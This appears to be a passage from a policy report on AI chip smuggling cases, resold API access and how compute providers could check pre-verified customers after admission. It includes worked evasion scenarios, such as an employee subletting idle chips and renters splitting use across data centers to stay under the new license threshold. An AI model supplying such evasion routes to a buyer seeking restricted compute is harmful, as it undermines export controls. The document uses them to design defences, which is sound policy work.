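The same manufacturer seems to have turned away another suspicious buyer. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* identifies the seller as Super Micro and the chip maker as probably Nvidia, although prosecutors name neither. The buyer ordered 232 servers worth $61.8 million, supposedly for a company in Thailand. In January 2024 the seller wrote back that it was worried the servers would end up in China. It had noticed that the Thai company wasn't included in the emails and one of the other companies involved was based in China.

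The chip maker also had to vet the order, and its employees were suspicious too. The seller put the order on hold and refunded the partial payment. Prosecutors later charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

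Prosecutors say the scheme involving Sun began around October 2023, the same month the Thai order first came up. Super Micro's staff may therefore have been turning away one false customer while the company's executives were helping another. Two cases are too few to show how often sellers' checks work, but they fit the finding from Rotterdam that better screening makes insiders more valuable.

### Straw buyers in Operation Gatekeeper

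Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Over about eight months, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip used for most advanced AI. They falsified paperwork about the goods and their recipients, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, which announced the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. More than $50 million in wire transfers to fund the scheme came from China.

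Hsu's main advantage was probably his American address. A seller doesn't need an export license to supply a customer in Texas. A straw buyer, who poses as the real customer, sends the chips abroad after the original seller's involvement has ended. O'Neill reports that one US technology company sold at least $60 million worth of GPUs to a Houston company. He doesn't name the buyer, but the location, dates and conduct match Hao Global's.

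O'Neill's affidavit supports the charge against Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn. Gong allegedly hired workers to cover Nvidia's labels with those of a company that doesn't seem to exist. Export records listed a Colorado company as the American party behind some of the shipments. Agents who visited its address found a co-working space where nobody knew of the company, and they could find no valid bank account or business activity. The front companies in the banana trade were much better disguised because they did sell bananas.

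Agents were already investigating when they received information on May 10, 2025, about pallets of GPUs at a warehouse in New Jersey. The information may have come from the logistics firm that leased the warehouse, since agents interviewed its representative the same day. The firm seems to have been an unwitting carrier. Its orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork normally includes. The representative had watched one of the supposed product inspections, seen Nvidia's name on the goods and taken photographs.

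Two days later an undercover agent went to the warehouse and talked to one of the workers, who said they were changing the labels for "export purposes." Agents then removed more than $30 million worth of GPUs and other equipment. Members of the network soon asked the worker whether there was camera footage and who had taken the equipment, so they apparently didn't know the government had it.

Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company. He allegedly helped organize inspections of the mislabeled goods and discussed giving the authorities false information about the customer. The charges against Gong and Yuan were unproven when the Justice Department announced them in December 2025.

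### A realtor, a computer dealer and Asian prosecutions

Prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They allege that the buyer was a company called Janford Realtor and that it had never completed a real-estate deal. An honest seller would have had good reason to ask why a real-estate company was buying data-center chips.

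A computer dealer attracts less suspicion. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) identifies him as Greg Lui of EarthMade Computer. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, using documents that falsely named customers who were allowed to receive them.

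The payments looked more unusual than the orders because they came from shipping companies, which normally charge for moving goods and don't pay for the goods themselves. According to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in ten months of 2024. A bank or supplier that knew where the money came from would have had reason to ask questions, even if the paperwork for each shipment looked fine.

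Prosecutors in Asia have also brought cases. Fortune reported in July 2025 that Singapore had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the end users of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. That investigation began with an anonymous tip. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have indicted nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers reached China.

EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US prosecutions over Nvidia equipment. The cases had led to guilty pleas and judgments, but also to a ruling that excluded key evidence, so some of the remaining charges may not end in convictions. The table shows what each kind of trust would have allowed if the charges are true.

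| US case | Who was trusted, and by whom | What the trust allowed | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Executives, by their own company; a foreign buyer, by the same company | Approval of orders despite compliance holds | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang is at large |
| Thai order | Brokers, by nobody for long | A partial payment, which the seller refunded | Three people charged |
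| Operation Gatekeeper | Straw buyers, by American sellers | Purchases without an export license | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan charged |
| Florida | A realtor, by suppliers of GPUs | Purchases in the realtor's name | Four people charged |
| EarthMade | A computer dealer, by suppliers of servers | Large orders that fitted its business | Owner indicted |

### Thieves who pose as carriers

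Criminals also steal computing hardware. In March 2026, US Customs and Border Protection's *CTPAT Alert* (2026) warned members that organized thieves were using stolen identities, fictitious pickups and hacked accounts on the online boards where carriers find loads. The alert listed enterprise computing hardware among the thieves' high-value targets. A thief who collects a load under a real carrier's name exploits much the same trust as a gang with a stolen release code. CTPAT members are the potential victims here, and the alert does not suggest that thieves used anyone's CTPAT status.

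The average theft in 2025 was worth $273,990. The servers in the Thai order cost about $266,000 each, and those in one of EarthMade's purchases cost about $281,000 each. A single AI server can therefore be worth as much as an average stolen load, which makes it an attractive target even for a thief with no interest in AI.

The alert doesn't separate AI servers from other hardware or trace where the stolen goods went, so it isn't evidence that thieves supply restricted buyers. It also gives two figures that can't be measuring the same thing: estimated losses of nearly $725 million in 2025, and a cost to the freight industry from cargo theft of $18 million a day, which would be about $6.6 billion a year.

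### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2023 onward, including more than 136,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). This is nearly twice what the unnamed buyer in the Super Micro case spent. Yet Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed in 2024, was little known in AI or hardware, according to APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, a repost of a Tom's Hardware article about a New York Times investigation.

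Megaspeed may have had, or claimed, a formal status with Nvidia. Its 2024 investor presentation referred to the largest "NCP (Nvidia Cloud Partner)" computing cluster, according to Crypto News Navigator. If Nvidia granted this status after vetting the company, Megaspeed would be the closest of these cases to pre-verification. But the company's own slides don't prove that Nvidia did so, or that partners faced lighter checks. Nvidia also sells most of its data-center GPUs through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware, so it often has no direct relationship with the final user.

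The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Investigators asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed therefore remained a customer for at least five months after the inquiry began. Investigators may not have told Nvidia of their concerns until they asked for the records, so this doesn't show that Nvidia ignored a warning.

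Singapore's police were also investigating Megaspeed, according to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025). In November 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation into the case. About a week later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can send them without a license. The reason was suspected diversion of chips to China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). An Entity List decision is administrative and doesn't require a conviction, so the suspected diversion remains unproved. Nvidia had earlier said it found no evidence that its chips were diverted.

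### Renting computing power abroad

Megaspeed was accused of making Nvidia chips available to Chinese companies or re-exporting them to China. The difference matters legally because the rules O'Neill describes cover the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. Sending a server to Shanghai without a license would be a crime, but a Chinese company that rents time on the same server in Malaysia doesn't receive it, so the rental may be lawful unless another rule bars that customer or its purpose.

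Suppose a company imports 1,000 restricted servers into Malaysia, and investigators find 600 of them running there for Chinese customers. Those 600 may not violate export rules, but investigators would still need to find the other 400. Crypto News Navigator reported that Megaspeed's imports far exceeded the usage shown in its data. This gap points more toward diversion than rental, but servers still waiting for installation could also explain it. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that there was no clear evidence of violations.

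A lawful rental can turn into evasion if a barred customer hides its identity, for example by having an unrestricted company sign the contract. The data-center owner would then trust a front company while the real user logged in from elsewhere. Inspecting the building would not reveal the evasion, because every server would be where it should be. Investigators would need to check who paid, who logged in and what work the machines did.

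The data-center owner renting out the computers may also be part of the deception. In the chip cases, the seller usually loses track of the goods after delivery, but a data-center owner can monitor its customer throughout the contract. This helps an honest owner notice problems and makes it harder for a dishonest one to claim ignorance.

### Resold access to AI models

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It thought attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with either cheap, capable open models or "illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

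An API lets other software send requests to a model. A reseller with an account can pass on requests from its own customers, so they get the access the provider thought it was giving to one account holder. The provider may be able to see the requests, but the account details identify only the reseller.

The finding is an official agency's assessment, based on incidents that organizations in several sectors reported. It is good evidence that attackers buy resold access, but not that they abuse pre-verified accounts. Resellers could have stolen other people's logins, opened accounts under false names or resold their own accounts against the provider's terms. Most of these accounts could be ordinary ones that nobody had vetted for access to restricted models or for unusually heavy use.

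These attackers also seem to have used resold access more for convenience than out of necessity. The agency said that they exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. If providers closed every resold account, some attackers would switch to open models, which they can download and use without an account. Resale would matter more for a restricted model that was much better at hacking than any open one, because a borrowed account might be the only way for attackers to use it.

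Account abuse is also less likely than chip smuggling to become public. Smuggling cases become known when prosecutors unseal an indictment, while a provider that finds a borrowed account can close it and may never tell anyone outside the company. Misuse of a contractor's login could be particularly hard to spot, because the contractor is authorized to use the system and the intruder's requests might look like ordinary work.

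## What the smuggling record implies for pre-verified compute customers

The case for expecting abuse of pre-verified compute access rests on three premises:

1. Verifying a customer in advance lowers the scrutiny of what that customer does later.
2. Some bad actors look for the route with the least scrutiny.
3. Vetting can't keep out everyone who gets in by deception, by recruiting an insider or by borrowing a login.

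If all three are true, some bad actors will work through verified accounts. That alone wouldn't make verification a mistake, just as it didn't make trusted lanes a mistake in the RAND model.

### Does verification lower scrutiny?

A provider can give verified customers faster service or a larger quota and still monitor them exactly as it monitors everyone else. A bad actor with verified status would then get more capacity but wouldn't find it easier to hide misuse. American air cargo has worked roughly this way since 2010, because known shippers' cargo on passenger aircraft still has to be physically screened.

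The main proposals for compute would add checks on large customers rather than relax them in return for verification. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make compute providers run "know your customer" (KYC) schemes, named after banks' identity checks. The schemes would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to cover developers of the most advanced AI and exclude smaller customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further. Providers would document each customer's intended projects, log all use under a verified identity and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified, and regulators would inspect the logs.

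Pre-verified customers can receive less scrutiny even when the monitoring rules stay the same. Suppose an intruder runs 50 chips' worth of work on someone else's account. That is half of a 100-chip quota, which is hard to miss, but only 5 percent of a 1,000-chip quota, which could pass for an ordinary busy week. Security staff with more alerts than they can investigate will also tend to start with the customers they know least about. If pre-verified status unlocks a restricted AI model, the provider has also deliberately removed a safeguard.

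### Do bad actors need a verified account?

Known-shipper status probably attracted few drug traffickers because they had other ways to send a box by air, and many people who want to misuse AI also have alternatives. The attackers in the British cybersecurity agency's November report used open models and resold access, and nothing they did required a verified account. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not take exceptionally large amounts of compute. Some of the people pursuing these uses could get enough at home or from smuggled chips.

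A verified account is worth much more to someone who needs capacity that ordinary accounts don't offer, or a restricted model with no open equivalent. The chip cases suggest that some buyers in China will pay hundreds of millions of dollars for capacity. Verified accounts also become more valuable as providers tighten the rules for ordinary ones.

### Can vetting keep them out?

The claim that vetting will miss some people is the safest of the three, but it is true of every check, so it matters more which people a given check would miss. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald want chip exporters to identify a customer's owners, directors, intended use and data-center locations, then search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. They rate such checks as medium in effectiveness, meaning that a sophisticated actor could get around them. The ratings are their own judgment, not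 test results.

Checks on whether a customer's declared use fits its line of business receive a low rating. Such checks might have caught the Florida realtor who allegedly bought data-center chips, but a better-funded group could set up or buy a company whose business justifies heavy computing, as cocaine traffickers did with banana exporters.

A check at admission cannot detect that an employee will take a bribe a year later, or that someone will copy an employee's password. A copied password can be harder to notice than a stolen container, because the employee still has the password and can go on using it.

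### Current US and EU rules

In 2009, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over the internet, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to a law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows that exclusion considerably.

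The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them abroad, to get a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will supply a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, are headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centers must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. If a data center takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, it needs a license at that point. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops.

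Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that operate as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent 500 H100s from each of two unconnected data centers without either reaching it.

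The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Straw buyers like the Houston company in Operation Gatekeeper might exploit this exemption.

The closest American equivalent to a trusted-trader program for compute is the Data Center Validated End User program, which began in October 2024 to speed up exports to data centers that BIS has approved in advance. In return, a data center may have to accept on-site inspections and limits on the computing power it provides to "entities or countries of concern," according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Avellar and Grunewald add that members must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. But BIS vets the data center,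 and the people who later log in are that data center's customers.

Congress may give BIS broader powers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill, which would let BIS regulate remote access itself, then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It was still pending when Avellar and Grunewald wrote about it later that year.

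An earlier attempt to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers lost political support. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose such checks, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mistakenly treats the order as having imposed the checks itself.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates mainly the companies that develop, supply or use AI systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then meet extra safety duties. The Act doesn't require companies that rent out chips to verify who their customers are.

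### An employee who sublets 200 chips

Suppose a drug-design company passes a provider's vetting and gets a quota of 1,000 H100s, of which it usually uses about 700. The employee who manages the account sublets 200 of the idle chips to a stranger for $1.50 per chip-hour, which brings in about $216,000 a month. The company stays within its quota, and every login is valid.

| | Could notice | Would miss without the others |
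|---|---|---|
| Provider | Use rising from 700 to 900 chips; logins from new places; a different kind of work | Whether the company approved the extra use, and who is paying for it |
| Company | A higher bill; jobs that match none of its projects | Where the logins come from, and who is behind them |
| Government agency | Tips about the subtenant; its owners; its dealings with other providers | That the subtenant is using this account |

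If the company pays $2 for each chip-hour it uses, its bill goes up by $288,000 a month, and someone in finance will probably ask why. If it pays a flat fee for 1,000 reserved chips, its bill doesn't change. The employee can also label the stranger's jobs with the name of a real project.

The provider might ask about the extra use, but it would normally write to the person who manages the account, who would reply that the company had started a new project. Asking the head of research would be much more likely to expose the sublet. If the provider also shared the login locations, the company could see that none of its staff worked in those places. The agency might be the only one of the three that knew the subtenant belonged to a restricted group, but it would have no reason to contact the company.

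The November rule might not help even if the subtenant were Chinese, because 200 H100s are only about a quarter of the threshold. The subtenant could get 800 chips through four such sublets at unconnected data centers, and each data center would stay below the threshold.

For audits of cloud customers, Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for the amount of computing used:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

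An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, 200 of them would do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a month and take four years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. The four sublets together would take one year, if the subtenant could split the training across separate sites, which is difficult. Subletting on this scale is therefore a poor way to train a leading model, but it would provide plenty of compute to run an existing one.

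### Constant observation, unknown purpose

Anyone who opens a truck's trailer can usually tell cocaine from bananas, even if a customs officer sees the truck only briefly. A compute provider that watches an account all day may still not know what the work is for, because the same job could be used to look for weaknesses in the customer's own network or in someone else's.

A provider that runs its own AI model can usually read customers' requests, whereas one that rents out chips may see only how heavily the chips are used. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring the content of customers' work on a large scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with techniques that protect privacy. It suggests looking for unusual patterns of use instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that providers can classify workloads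 accurately when customers cooperate, but that researchers hadn't systematically tested this against customers who disguise their work.

Compute also differs from cargo in how the harm adds up. Ten tonnes of cocaine do about the same damage in one container as in 200, so customs can judge a program by the total it lets through. A single misuse of a very capable model might do more harm than thousands of minor frauds. Suppose verification prevents 100 minor frauds a year but raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. There would be fewer incidents, but expected harm would rise if the catastrophe were worse than 100,000 of those frauds combined.

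The number of chips an account can use is a poor guide to this danger, because an account with a small quota might have access to a restricted model. A provider should therefore base its checks on the worst harm someone could do with the account. For the most dangerous capabilities, it should probably approve each project before it starts, since a review afterward may come too late.

### Checks after admission

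The cargo record suggests five checks that could make a verified account less useful to a bad actor. All cost money, and most give the provider or the government more information about honest customers.

#### Random review of trusted customers

A provider could pick jobs at random from trusted accounts and ask the company to name the project and a second employee who can confirm it. In the subletting example, the stranger's work uses 200 of the 900 busy chips, so a job picked in proportion to chip time has a 22 percent chance of being the stranger's. Ten picks would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the stranger's jobs. If the reviewer caught the employee's lie only half the time, ten picks would still have a 69 percent chance of exposing the sublet. Random checks like these are much more likely to catch misuse that runs for months than a single smuggled truckload.

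Customers should have to explain a job quickly when asked. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking for smuggling by giving data centers 24 to 48 hours to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office. A similar deadline for explaining a job would leave a dishonest employee less time to invent a project.

Customers will object to describing unreleased research to a provider that may also be a competitor. Inspectors could learn far more by reading customers' code, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers for treaties. Code inspection would need little new technology but raises privacy and security concerns. For routine reviews, a project name and a second person's confirmation would usually be enough, and the provider could ask for more if the answers didn't fit.

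Electrical measurements are less intrusive. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, using a coil that needs no access to the customer's data. A statistical model was trained on the current from permitted work, in this case idling and running AI models. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows in which the GPU was doing prohibited training, even when the training was disguised in five different ways. This partly fills the gap in testing against disguised work. But the method depends on a complete record of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the record, the model raised a false alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time. The method also identifies the type of work, not who is doing it, so it would miss a subtenant who did the same type of work as the company.

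#### New checks when ownership or use changes

Avellar and Grunewald say their customer checks work before a sale but not as ongoing monitoring. A provider could repeat them when a customer gets a new owner, starts paying from a different company's account or moves into a new kind of work. The November rule has a similar trigger for data centers that begin serving restricted customers.

Automated searches of company registers make repeat checks fairly cheap, though the results are only as accurate as the registers. False alarms would cost more than the searches. Young AI companies often take on investors and change plans, and a provider that restarted full vetting each time would soon start ignoring its alerts. It could instead run new checks only after a change of control or a large, lasting change in use.

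The privacy objection concerns the files on owners and directors, which the provider would have to keep and update. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites a think tank's view that customer verification by cloud providers is incompatible with privacy rules. Banks collect much the same information because the law requires it, so a clear legal duty would probably answer part of this objection, though the files would be just as attractive to hackers.

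#### Fewer people with powerful logins

When one shipping company in Rotterdam limited who could see its release codes, fraud fell sharply. A compute customer could likewise let only a few employees create users or start very large jobs, and require those employees to log in with physical security keys, which can't be copied and sent by email.

This would do a lot against stolen passwords but little against the employee in the example, who manages the account and would be among the few people with powerful logins. To stop him, the company would need a second person to approve every new user, preferably someone he didn't choose. Researchers would then sometimes wait for access, perhaps in the middle of an urgent experiment. People with powerful logins would also become more obvious targets for bribes and threats. Recording where they log in from would help protect them, but some would see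 it as surveillance by their employer.

#### A complete incident log

A log of suspicious events is most useful if it covers several providers, because a customer who is refused by one provider, or reaches its limit, can go to another. Avellar and Grunewald propose a system like the one American banks use to warn each other of possible fraud. In the subletting example, this system might connect four small oddities that four data centers had each dismissed.

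A compute log should include refused applications and the kind of event that CBP's log tended to miss, such as a failed break-in that a customer reports. Someone should regularly compare the log with independent records such as bills. Avellar and Grunewald plan a similar comparison for customer checks. BIS would match sellers' reports against export licenses and shipping records, because a seller that wants to avoid attention could leave out a large customer.

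A shared log could seriously harm an honest company, because one mistaken entry might cut it off from every provider at once, and it might never learn why. The log would have to distinguish culprits from victims and let companies see and correct their entries. Much of the log could work without customers' data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal limit, without looking at data or code. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reported that the industry expects stricter identity checks and monitoring to raise its costs.

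#### Written grounds for suspension

A provider loses revenue when it suspends a large customer, so it has a reason to accept weak explanations. Written rules make such leniency harder to hide. They could list the events that lead the provider to question a customer, reduce its quota or suspend it, and require staff to record why they took no action. CBP had no such written criteria when an airline stayed in CTPAT through dozens of incidents.

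The rules should let staff act on a single serious event without waiting for a pattern. They should also protect honest customers, because cutting off a hospital's computing by mistake could hurt patients. Publishing every trigger would show bad actors how far they could go, so a provider might publish the general grounds and an appeals process but keep the exact thresholds private. The written reasons may contain confidential details of a customer's work, and only the people deciding the case and any appeal need to see them.

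A provider can also respond more precisely than customs. CBP's main sanctions apply to a whole company, while a provider can pause one suspicious job within minutes and leave the customer's other work running.
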